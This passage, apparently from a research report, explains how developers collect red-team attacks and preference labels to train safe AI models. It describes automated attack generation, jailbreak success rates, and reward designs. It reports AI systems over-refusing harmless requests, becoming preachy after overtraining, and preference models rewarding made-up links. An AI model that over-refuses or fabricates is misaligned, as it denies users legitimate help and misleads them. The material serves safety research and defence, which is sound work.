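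2. The new model wrote two replies to each hostile prompt. Another language model read the prompt, the replies and one of the principles, and estimated the probability that each reply was the better one. These estimates became comparisons for training a preference model.

Under one principle, the model picks the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This is a higher standard than avoiding harm alone, since such a person would rarely answer a worried person's question with "I can't answer that." If the standard is wrong, the researchers can rewrite a sentence and have the model relabel the data, whereas Anthropic's earlier approach would have required new comparisons from people.

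The preference model learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 machine-labelled ones for harmlessness. People had written 42,496 of the hostile prompts during earlier red-teaming, and a language model wrote the rest. The method saves people from judging harm but still depends on them to invent attacks. The red-teamers who wrote those prompts had already read the replies, so the method didn't spare them that exposure.

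The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged it more harmless than the assistants trained on human harm labels. The comparison was uneven, because these crowdworkers were following new instructions to prefer engaged replies, while the human labels were collected when workers judged only harm. The result shows that the complete method works, but not that machine labels would beat human labels collected under the same principles.

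The method also had its own version of the therapy problem. With too much training, the assistant became harsh towards people who asked hostile questions, or told people in nearly every reply that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Any training signal that rewards good refusals can produce exaggerated ones if the developer trains on it too much. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory replies, which seemed to help. They also got better results when they trained on the labelling model's probabilities instead of turning each one into a firm choice. When the labelling model reasoned step by step first, its estimates were almost all close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

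### Rewarding safe partial answers

The methods so far mainly teach an assistant how to refuse well, while OpenAI's more recent approach aims to have it give as much help as it safely can. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but the model had learned to respond based on the user's apparent intention.

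The new training judges the reply instead. The assistant learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one model scores each reply for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply can count as helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering something constructive instead, so a thoughtful refusal scores higher than a flat one. This rewards the "hostage negotiator" behavior that a model couldn't learn from Anthropic's 2022 data.

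Sparrow's reinforcement learning put its two scores on a common scale and then added them. Multiplying the scores has different effects. The table compares the two methods using invented scores for four replies to a risky request.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
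| General overview with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Overview that includes one risky detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 1.6 |

If the scores are added, the flat refusal barely beats the full instructions, and it would lose if the safety model scored the instructions 0.2 instead of 0. If the scores are multiplied, anything seriously unsafe gets zero. But the reply in the last row still scores slightly higher than the safe overview, so multiplying can reward an assistant for giving up some safety in exchange for a lot of helpfulness. Whether it does depends on how much the safety model lowers its score for small violations.

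Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They took 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from ChatGPT users and had three to five people compare the two replies to each. The reviewers used their own judgement, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the old version, which was trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, with ties making up the rest. Replies rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

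The results were more mixed in the automated tests. On openly malicious requests for illicit help, the new version was slightly less safe than the old one, although the researchers think its extra failures were mostly mild. The drop in safety is a plausible side effect of training an assistant to look for something it can say.

The people involved do very different work from Anthropic's red-teamers. Specialists write a detailed policy for each kind of harm, models apply it during training, and human reviewers check a sample at the end. The specialists, rather than crowdworkers, therefore make the hardest decisions. OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour, for example, allows a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not instructions that would make a theft materially easier. If the specialists draw that line in the wrong place, every reward will repeat the error, whereas crowdworkers would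 at least disagree about where the line belongs.

Later research has kept looking for alternatives to the flat refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a general shift towards explanations and safer alternatives. It proposes a method that keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the reply towards more constructive wording.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Developers' own tests suggest that their assistants now rarely refuse harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, refused 0.23% of harmless requests on potentially sensitive topics. The rate was 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Most of the wrongful refusals by Opus 4.5 involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Meta's 0.05% rate in 2023 came from ordinary prompts, so it is not comparable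 with these rates.

System cards from 2026 describe similar results. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 had "very low rates of over-refusal" on requests related to its usage policy, user well-being and bias. It described the rate for Claude Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than Mythos 5 had.

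Reducing harmful replies can still increase needless refusals. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones. A model can therefore refuse few harmless requests on average and still have a serious problem in one field, where the people affected may be the defenders a developer most wants to help.

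Users can also meet refusals that have nothing to do with how the assistant learned to reply. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that block certain requests to Claude Fable, and it acknowledges that they stop some harmless uses out of caution. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports on outside companies' tests of Fable 5. In one broad set of tests, the system handed about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model. Another tester found that it refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says the classifiers for Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Better comparisons from red-teamers wouldn't change these refusals, so a developer should measure the assistant and the complete product separately.

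Developers should also check whose requests the assistant refuses. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an outside audit of Anthropic's published comparisons, cites research in which the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness was sharper for some demographic groups, which could add to the harm that marginalized communities already face. If an assistant has mostly seen a group's name in attacks, it may treat an ordinary question about that group as another attack. Collecting ordinary requests on the same subjects is a sensible precaution. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2022, when it suggested that its most trusted workers ask for help with things that only looked bad, such as turning an angry email full of swear words into a friendly one.

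## Collecting in rounds and adding machine-written attacks

A comparison records what one person thought of two replies from a particular version of a model. Training on comparisons changes the model, so the old ones provide little information about its new replies. Developers therefore collect data in rounds, in which people talk to the current version and the developer retrains it on what they recorded before the next round begins.

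### Build it, Break it, Fix it

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook used an early form of this loop in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) to improve a classifier that marks messages as safe or offensive. They borrowed the method from contests in writing secure software. People attacked the classifier directly, with no assistant involved.

1. **Build.** The researchers trained a classifier on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.
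2. **Break.** Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but hoped the classifier would mark safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries for each. The points didn't affect their pay.
3. **Fix.** The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that had fooled it, together with the earlier data and some harmless chat.
4. **Repeat.** In later rounds, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one.

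Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 successful attacks. The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who had no classifier to beat, and trained a second series of classifiers on these messages.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' average score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Messages that got past every classifier in use | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% |
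| F1 on attacks from all rounds, after training on the attacks so far | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |
| F1 on the same attacks, after training on as many ordinary offensive messages | 27.4 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

The two series of classifiers were trained on the same number of new examples, so quantity can't explain the 26-point gap after round 3. The third thousand ordinary messages barely improved the classifier. People with no classifier to beat often relied on swearing, and 18.2% of their messages contained a word from a standard list of obscenities, compared with 1.2% of the round 3 attacks. By round 3, attackers used more negation, and readers needed to understand a figure of speech or know something about the world to see why some of their messages were offensive.

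Attacks also go out of date quickly. In round 3, 83.2% of the workers' messages got past the original classifier, but the newest one caught about 78% of these. If the researchers had kept collecting against the original, most of the "successful" attacks would have been ones the newest classifier could already catch.

The rise in F1 makes the last classifier look better than it is. The test includes the messages that workers had used to beat the first two retrained classifiers, and each of those two scores zero on its own failures because those messages were chosen for beating it. Workers had not yet attacked the third. When they did, this time by continuing a conversation, their average score went back up to 2.89. A message can be harmless alone and insulting as a reply, as when one worker told a person who loved reading that menus don't count.

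Retraining also lowered the classifier's F1 on the original Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0. The final classifier caught slightly more of the offensive comments, but the share of its flags that were correct dropped from 85% to 71%. Training on attacks had made it more likely to flag ordinary text, similar to how too much red-team data can make an assistant refuse harmless requests.

### Anthropic's three batches

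An assistant's preference model also goes out of date. After enough RLHF, the assistant's typical reply scores higher than nearly anything people have compared, and the preference model has to rank replies of a quality that is rare in its training data. Bai and colleagues thought this shortage of high-quality replies explained why their preference models became less reliable at high scores, so they had people compare replies from the improved assistants.

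They collected three batches, shown here in thousands of comparisons.

| Batch | What people talked to | Helpfulness | Red-team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early model trained to act as if it had just read sample dialogues of good conduct | 44 | 42 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a preference model picking the best of several replies, usually 16 | 52 | 2 |
| Weekly updates | A succession of RLHF assistants | 22 | 0 |
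| Total | | 118 | 44 |

Red-team data makes up about 27% of the total. It was nearly half of the first batch, 4% of the second and none of the third, so about 95% of the red-team comparisons involve the earliest and weakest model. Of the 38,961 attacks Ganguli and colleagues count, 3,981 were on later rejection-sampling models and 7,871 on later RLHF models. But they trained their preference model for harm on attacks against the early model, and used the attacks on later models mainly to measure how well the training had worked.

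Rejection sampling gave people better replies to compare before any new assistant was ready, but it was slow because the model had to write many replies to every message. When workers pointed this out, Anthropic raised their pay.

The weekly updates ran for about five weeks. Each time, the researchers had workers talk to their best assistants, added the new comparisons to all the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new assistant. They averaged about 4,400 comparisons a week, from some 1,100 conversations. A developer can read a good sample of a round this size before starting the next.

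The new comparisons were harder to predict. The final preference model agreed with people's choices 74% of the time on the base batch, 70% on the rejection-sampling batch and 67% on the weekly batch, where guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that people were now distinguishing between good replies and better ones, which is what the preference model needed to learn. But people may also agree with each other less when both replies are good, so harder comparisons aren't always more informative.

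### A controlled test of fresh data

Workers clearly preferred the assistants from the weekly updates to earlier ones, but those assistants also had about 20% more training data and better training settings. To rule out these explanations, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants with identical settings and nearly the same amount of data. One used the base batch of about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, and the other used a mixture of about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

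A developer with a fixed budget can reasonably conclude that it should spread its comparisons over several versions of the model. But the test doesn't show that the weekly updates caused the benefit, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. Anthropic also kept inviting back the workers who wrote the most varied and sophisticated conversations. Bai and colleagues think the quality of the workforce probably improved during the project, so part of the benefit may have come from better judges.

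The test also covered only helpfulness, because the weekly batch included no red-team comparisons. The closest evidence on attacks is the Facebook experiment, which involved a classifier and single messages.

### Keeping the replies varied

Reinforcement learning makes an assistant favor the kinds of reply that score well, so two replies to the same message become more alike and people have less to choose between. Anthropic discarded comparisons in which people marked the weakest preference, so a developer following its method could pay for many comparisons between near-identical replies and then have to discard them.

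Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by deploying several assistants at once, some from different weeks and others from different points in the same training run. They also varied the proportions of helpfulness and red-team data over the project. When two assistants answer the same message, each person's choice between the answers also helps the developer evaluate the assistants. People preferred the later versions, but by different margins from those the preference model had predicted, a problem that the model's scores alone had not revealed.

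The researchers thought that mixing versions would "perhaps" make the data more varied, but they report no measurement of this. A developer could check by tracking how similar the two replies are in each round, and bring back an older version when the replies become too similar.

### Whether the red-team data worked

Ganguli and colleagues tested four kinds of assistant: a plain model with one sample dialogue, a model with 14 sample dialogues, a rejection-sampling model and an RLHF model. They built each in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Only the last two kinds used the red-team comparisons, through a preference model trained on them. Red-teamers got an assistant at random and didn't know which kind it was.

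The researchers had a preference model score every reply and recorded the worst score in each conversation. By this measure, RLHF assistants became significantly harder to attack as they got larger, and the other three kinds showed no trend. Assistants that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, although the largest RLHF assistant matched them. Much of the rejection-sampling assistants' safety seemed to come from evasive replies.

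The trend for RLHF is weaker evidence than it looks, because those assistants had been trained to raise a preference model's score and so had an advantage on a test that used one. The red-teamers' own ratings of their success, which the training didn't target, showed no clear trend with size for any of the four kinds of assistant. Each RLHF assistant was also trained with a preference model of its own size, so the larger assistants had better preference models. The test can't separate this from any benefit of a larger assistant.

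The result for rejection sampling is more convincing. It used the same underlying model as the 14-dialogue assistant and changed only which replies people saw, yet it was harder to attack by both the scores and the red-teamers' ratings. The preference model had evidently learned to recognise many harmful replies from the red-team comparisons, even if it had not learned what makes a good refusal.

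All the assistants still produced some very harmful replies. Training had even created a new weakness, since the role-play attacks that staff discovered relied on the RLHF assistant's tendency to be helpful. Attacks on a less helpful model would probably not reveal this kind of problem, which is a good reason to keep red-teaming after each round of training.

### Counting violations per hour

Developers need some way to decide when another round is no longer worth the money and the exposure. For *Llama 2*, Meta measured how many prompts each person found per hour that made the model break its safety rules:

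violations per person-hour = prompts that drew a violation / (people × hours each)

More than 350 people took part in Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Meta used the data from these exercises to train the next versions of the model. Over several rounds, the average number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating response from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

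Suppose 20 people each work for five hours at $20 an hour, for a total of 100 person-hours and $2,000.

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per person-hour | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Violations found | 180 | 45 |
| Time to find one | 33 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Wages per violation | $11 | $44 |

The later exercise costs the same but produces a quarter as many failures. Because failures are rarer, people also read fewer harmful replies per hour.

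Small exercises give unreliable rates. If violations turn up independently, a true average of 45 in 100 person-hours will usually give a count between about 32 and 58, or a measured rate of 0.32 to 0.58 per person-hour. With only 10 person-hours, the expected count is 4.5, and anything from 1 to 9 would be unsurprising. Even if 100 person-hours turn up no violations, the true rate could still be about 0.03 per person-hour, or one every 33 person-hours.

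Meta also tested each new version on the prompts that had made the previous one fail. On average, the new version withstood 90% of them, while the hourly rate fell by only 75% over several rounds. Old attacks are an easier test because the model may have trained on them. They are useful for catching failures that return, but a developer that relies on them will overestimate its progress.

The rate of violations can fall for reasons other than a better model. The red-teamers may be running out of ideas, or the developer may have moved them to a harder subject. So some of them should attack the old version in the same week that others attack the new one, without knowing which version they have. If they find violations in the old version as often as before, the new version has probably improved. The rate also counts mild and severe violations equally, and a model can lower it by refusing everything,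 so the developer also needs a severity score and a test with harmless requests.

The acceptable rate of successful attacks varies by model, so a developer could set a limit in advance for each type of harm and stop collecting when newly recruited red-teamers' success rate stays below it for two rounds in a row. New recruits matter because people who have attacked the model for months tend to repeat what used to work.

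### Attacks written by models

The cost of $44 per violation makes it tempting to let a language model write the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write questions for a chatbot based on the same model, and used a classifier to detect offensive replies. Gopher wrote 500,000 questions without any example attacks to imitate, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

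By comparison, Anthropic's crowdworkers reported success in about 35% of attacks and earned at least $1.50 per attack. They would have needed almost 53,000 attacks, costing about $79,000, to get as many successes. This comparison is rough because the models and definitions of success were different, and a human attack usually lasted several exchanges.

Perez and colleagues also made the questions more effective, but less varied. When they used reinforcement learning to reward questions that drew offensive replies, the success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The model kept reusing one idea that worked, as the crowdworkers had with their insult template. Penalizing the model for straying too far from its original writing kept the questions more varied.

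With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those that paid workers wrote for Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue project. The researchers measured variety by how much wording the questions shared, so two questions about the same harm could count as different if they used different words.

People and models made the chatbot fail in different ways. The human questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the machine methods and 2.3% for the simplest one. Free-form red-teaming produces too few polite attacks, and models can write more of them cheaply. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other. Their machine methods also depended on people, because the classifier that found the offensive replies was trained on human labels from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

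*Active Attacks* (2025) brings back rounds to address the loss of variety. It trains a model to write attacks for safety training, with a toxicity classifier providing the reward. The researchers periodically retrain the target model on the attacks collected so far. The old attacks then stop earning rewards, so the attacking model has to look for new weaknesses. This is Build it, Break it, Fix it with a model instead of crowdworkers. On a head-to-head measure of attack success, the method scored 31.28%, compared with 0.07% for the best earlier method, and used 6% more computation. But the attacking model can only learn to find harms that the toxicity classifier recognises.

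### How much of the data models write

In 2022, Anthropic was already training its first assistant with more than two and a half times as many machine-written practice prompts as prompts from people's conversations. A model wrote its prompts by imitating about ten good human examples at a time. Bai and colleagues found that the assistant learned about as efficiently from these prompts as from the human ones, and they combined the two for variety.

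*Constitutional AI* used about 42,000 hostile prompts written by people and 140,000 written by a model. The reinforcement learning stage added another 491,000 from a model, which reduced the share written by people from 23% to about 6%.

The data depends on people more than those percentages suggest, because a model that continues a list of human examples mostly produces similar ones. If none of the red-teamers asked for malicious code, half a million imitations may not include such requests either. A thousand human attacks on a new subject could be more useful to the developer than another hundred thousand variations on familiar attacks.

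Other developers have mixed human and machine-written attacks too. Among the widely used red-team datasets that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare, Anthropic's 2022 collection came from people, AdvBench (2023) has 500 machine-written items, and HarmBench (2024) has roughly 2,400 test cases that combine human and machine work. Some of the practitioners the researchers interviewed built new datasets by repurposing existing ones, so one project's omissions can carry over to the next.

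### What people and models each do well

The largest comparison of people and automated tools favours automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a secret. When users automated at least some of their work on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked by hand. Automation did best on tasks that required searching through many possibilities. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times as fast as those who used automation.

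Only about 5% of the cases involved any automation, and users chose whether to automate, so those who did may have been more skilled or persistent. The researchers also treated any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, which builds persistence into the definition. Their company, Dreadnode, runs the platform and provides code for automating attacks on it. The challenges suit automation because a program can immediately confirm whether the user has obtained the secret. It is much harder to check automatically whether a reply is demeaning or dangerous.

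Developers can try to add human variety by giving the attacking model a character to play. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), characters with relevant expertise raised the attack success rate to 16%, about 45% higher than the baseline method's rate. Characters based on ordinary users made the attacks more varied but less successful than the baseline. The researchers warn that these characters can be stereotypes and are far from capturing real people's expertise and experience. A model playing a stay-at-home mother repeats what it has read about such people, so it may miss a problem that a real one knows about but nobody has written down.

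People can also write the characters and have the model write the attacks. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) studied 11 human red-teamers who worked this way. The red-teamers were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote a character in the first person than in the third. This fits the concern that inventing harmful conversations can distress people more than reading them. Writing in the third person may be easier on red-teamers, but the study is too small to show that it reduces distress.

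Many practitioners remain wary of automation. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red-teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. One interviewee argued that recognising harmful content often takes human emotional understanding. Both attacking models and the models that judge their results have improved a great deal since 2025.

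*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) sets out the main benefits and risks of automating red-teaming. Automation saves time and money, covers more risks and spares people from distressing material. But relying on it too much can leave human red-teamers with less control over their work, and their expertise depends on using their own judgement. For training data, this suggests using models for volume and retesting, and people for new ideas. In each round, people could explore freely and a model could write variations on what they found. People could then judge a sample that includes replies the classifier had passed as safe, because harms it can't recognise would otherwise go unnoticed.

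### People still write the instructions

Someone also has to write the attacking model's task description. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming projects, 38 manual and 190 automated. They then rewrote the instructions from five exercises with human red-teamers, including Anthropic's 2022 project, into 45 versions that varied in which harms they named and how precisely. A model used each version to write 100 attacks on each of five target models, for 22,500 in all.

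Success rates depended significantly on how the instructions were worded. Instructions that named a broad area of harm or one very specific harm worked better than those in between, and short or long instructions worked better than medium-length ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they included explicit definitions. The researchers found the same patterns when they used a leading commercial-grade model as both attacker and target.

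Because the attackers were models, the results may not hold for people. They also measure how often attacks succeeded rather than how varied the attacks were, and a developer might accept a lower success rate to get data on a wider range of harms. But the experiment does show that an automated round reflects what its author chose to look for. Feffer and colleagues argue that developers should publish the instructions along with the results.

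### What developers disclose

Developers disclose little of this in current system cards. Anthropic mentions adversarial testing by people in its September 2026 statement, quoted earlier, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind mention human data only in general terms. None of them gives the number of human attacks used in training, the share of attacks written by models, or the model versions that people attacked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether today's red-team data comes mostly from attacks on recent versions or, as in 2022, from attacks on an early one. A developer could answer much of that question with a table as short as Anthropic's, listing the number of comparisons in each batch and the model that produced the replies.

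## Checking whether the labels can be trusted

Outsiders could learn from a list of batch sizes and model versions how much data a developer has, but not how often labellers chose the right reply. Even well-meaning labellers click the wrong button, get facts wrong or disagree about what is harmful. Honest mistakes are easier to find than deliberate mislabelling, because nobody is trying to hide them.

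### Four kinds of check

| Check | What staff do | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot-checks of writing | Read a sample of each person's conversations | Templates and low effort | Poor choices by people who write well |
| Known-answer items | Mix in pairs of replies for which staff have agreed on the answer | Guessing, inattention, misunderstood instructions | Errors on subjects where staff don't know the answer |
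| Independent review | Have other people judge the same replies | One person's slips and unusual habits | Mistakes that most people make |
| Agreement statistics | Calculate how often people agree beyond chance | Vague or subjective questions | Whether the answer people agree on is right |

Free-form conversations have no answer key, so testing people against known answers requires a separate task with prepared conversations. Suppose that task has 20 pairs and a pass mark of 15. Someone who guesses has a 2% chance of passing, while someone who is right 90% of the time has a 99% chance.

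If three people each pick the better reply 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But the developer pays for three judgements to get one better label, and could have spent the money on three different conversations. Anthropic mostly chose variety, and Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth about as much as a smaller dataset with more checking.

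### Choosing workers by how they write

Bai and colleagues selected workers by the quality of their conversations rather than the accuracy of their labels. They guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations would also be better judges of the replies, and writing was simpler to check than labels. They reviewed the roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers who had produced about 80% of the data, listed those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and kept working with them throughout the project. They also banned a few others for very poor work and vetted freelancers on Upwork in a similar way.

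The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs of replies. They agreed about 63% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points either way. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 63% is only about a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. You would see the same rate if both sides recognised the better reply in 26% of pairs and guessed on the rest, agreeing on half of those by chance, or if each side were right about 75% of the time and made independent mistakes.

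*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the rate of agreement between labellers and researchers, because labellers with the same training are more likely to agree with one another than with researchers.

Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 pairs were unusually hard, because their preference model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The largest preference model's choices also matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers' did. This could happen if many of the workers' mistakes were random, because training on thousands of comparisons averages out random mistakes and keeps the preferences the workers shared.

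Training can't remove mistakes that most workers share. Although Anthropic had told workers that "lying isn't helpful", they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A preference model trained on those choices can learn to reward made-up links. In a separate test, the preference model scored a confident but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an admission of ignorance.

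The 63% figure doesn't show whether choosing people by their writing helped. Showing that would require comparing the people Anthropic selected with those it didn't.

### How far reviewers agreed about attacks

Ganguli and colleagues checked a different judgement, the red-teamers' ratings of their own success. They took 500 attacks on each of two models and had three other people rate each attack on the same scale from 0 to 4. They then calculated Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after allowing for chance:

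kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose three reviewers say whether each of four attacks succeeded:

| Attack | Yes | No | Pairs of reviewers who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

Eight of the 12 pairs agree, so the observed agreement is 0.67. Half of all the answers are "yes", so two answers picked at random match with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.33. Chance agreement is higher when one answer is much more common. If 90% of the answers were "no", random answers would match 82% of the time, so reviewers who agreed on 82% of attacks would have a kappa of 0.

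For the real attacks, kappa was 0.32 among all four raters, including the red-teamer. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as successes and all others as failures, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red-teamer's rating. Ganguli and colleagues describe this as "poor to fair agreement". By the same formula, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26.

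The five-point scale accounts for some of the disagreement, because Fleiss's kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as disagreeing just as much as a 0 and a 4. Agreement was higher without the red-teamers, which suggests that they judged their own attacks somewhat differently from other people, perhaps because they knew what they had been trying to get the model to do. If about 35% of the reviewers' answers were "yes", a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two reviewers agreed on roughly 80% of attacks. That is good enough for comparing models over hundreds of attacks, but one reviewer's verdict on one attack is not very reliable.

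A developer that gets a low kappa should check whether its question is too general before blaming its workers. In the Sparrow project, people agreed much more about whether a reply had broken a specific rule than about whether it was harmful in general.

### Separating a weak model from a skilled attacker

Some of Anthropic's red-teamers were much better at the job than others, and about 50 people supplied most of the attacks. A model could therefore look weak because it happened to face the best attackers.

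Suppose Ana's attacks average 2.5 out of 4 on any model and Ben's average 1.0. Ana attacks model A 80 times and model B 20 times, while Ben does the reverse. Attacks on model A then average 2.2 and attacks on model B average 1.3, although the two models are equally easy to attack.

Ganguli and colleagues dealt with this by estimating a random intercept for each person, which is a number for how far that person's results tend to be above or below average:

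result = model's effect + effect of the plan's harmfulness + platform's effect + person's intercept + random error

In the example, Ana's intercept is +0.75 and Ben's is −0.75. Subtracting these gives both models a score of 1.75 and removes the false difference. The method assumes that everyone's intercept comes from the same bell-shaped distribution, which pulls the estimates for people with few attacks towards zero, so someone who succeeded in their only two attacks isn't rated as exceptionally skilled.

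Anthropic also assigned models at random, which makes such imbalances less likely. But when a few people do most of the work, a chance imbalance in their assignments can still distort the averages. The main comparisons between models still held after the adjustment.

When red-teamers rate their own results, a person's high intercept may reflect skill at attacking or a tendency to give high ratings. This doesn't matter for comparing models, because the calculation removes both effects, but it makes the intercept a poor basis for deciding whom to invite back. The method also assumes that each person has the same advantage against every model. Someone who is good at role-play attacks, which work best on very helpful models, doesn't fit that assumption.

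Anthropic did not adjust its preference models for how many choices each person made, so a person who made 2,000 choices had 100 times as much influence as someone who made 20.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, argue that much of the disagreement between raters reflects real differences between people rather than error, and that developers should record those differences. They recruited 123 people in the United States from several age and ethnic groups, and had each person answer 16 safety questions about each of 350 of the hostile conversations collected for Google's LaMDA. Most projects have only three to five raters per conversation. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as going suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

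The remaining 104 people often disagreed. White raters were significantly more likely than others to agree with one another, and multiracial raters were significantly less likely. But Latino raters had the highest agreement by a standard measure of reliability between raters, so the choice of statistic can change which group looks most consistent.

Google's safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the majority's in 34% of them. In 30% the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe, and in 4% the reverse. The experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have noticed violations that others missed. But a developer that used their labels as known answers would mark most people wrong on about a third of the conversations. Clear cases, such as whether a reply gives instructions for a burglary, make better known-answer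 items.

The argument for averaging labels is that people make many careless mistakes, and a preference model has to give each reply one score. If a question has a right answer, a majority vote is usually closer to it than one person's label.

The argument for keeping raters' disagreements is that a majority vote also removes consistent minority views. Suppose everyone in a group that makes up 10% of raters finds a certain reply demeaning, and nobody else does. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will flag the reply less than 3% of the time, and a majority of a larger panel will flag it even less often. A preference model trained on individual choices keeps some of this information. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, it learns to score A about 0.85 higher. But reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards A for everyone.

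Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet reliably separate sincere differences from carelessness or poor task design. A developer could help tell these apart by asking people to relabel a few conversations a week later. Someone who changes their answer was probably unsure or inattentive, while a difference between groups that appears both times is more likely to be real.

Averaging people's labels makes sense for factual questions, such as whether a reply gave medical advice. For questions about insult or prejudice, the developer should keep each person's label, since it can't be recovered from an average, and compare labels across groups before deciding how the assistant should behave.

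### Audits of the released data

Anthropic published its comparisons, and outside researchers have been checking them since. Their error rates differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the released comparisons and had all ten score every pair. For about 25% of pairs, the models on average preferred the reply that the worker had rejected. They called the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs incorrect, because a model trained only on those pairs did worse than guessing. They called the next 20% ambiguous, because a model trained on those did about as well as guessing. In one ambiguous pair, someone asks for help with a running routine, and both replies ask what kind they want.

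GPT-4's choices partly support this ranking. They matched the workers' choices on 96% of the 500 highest-scoring pairs in a separate set and on only 16% of the 500 lowest. But the reward models were trained on the same workers' choices, so their scores would also count against a sincere but unusual preference. Preference models trained on this kind of data typically match people's choices only about 70% of the time, so disagreement with a quarter of the labels isn't surprising.

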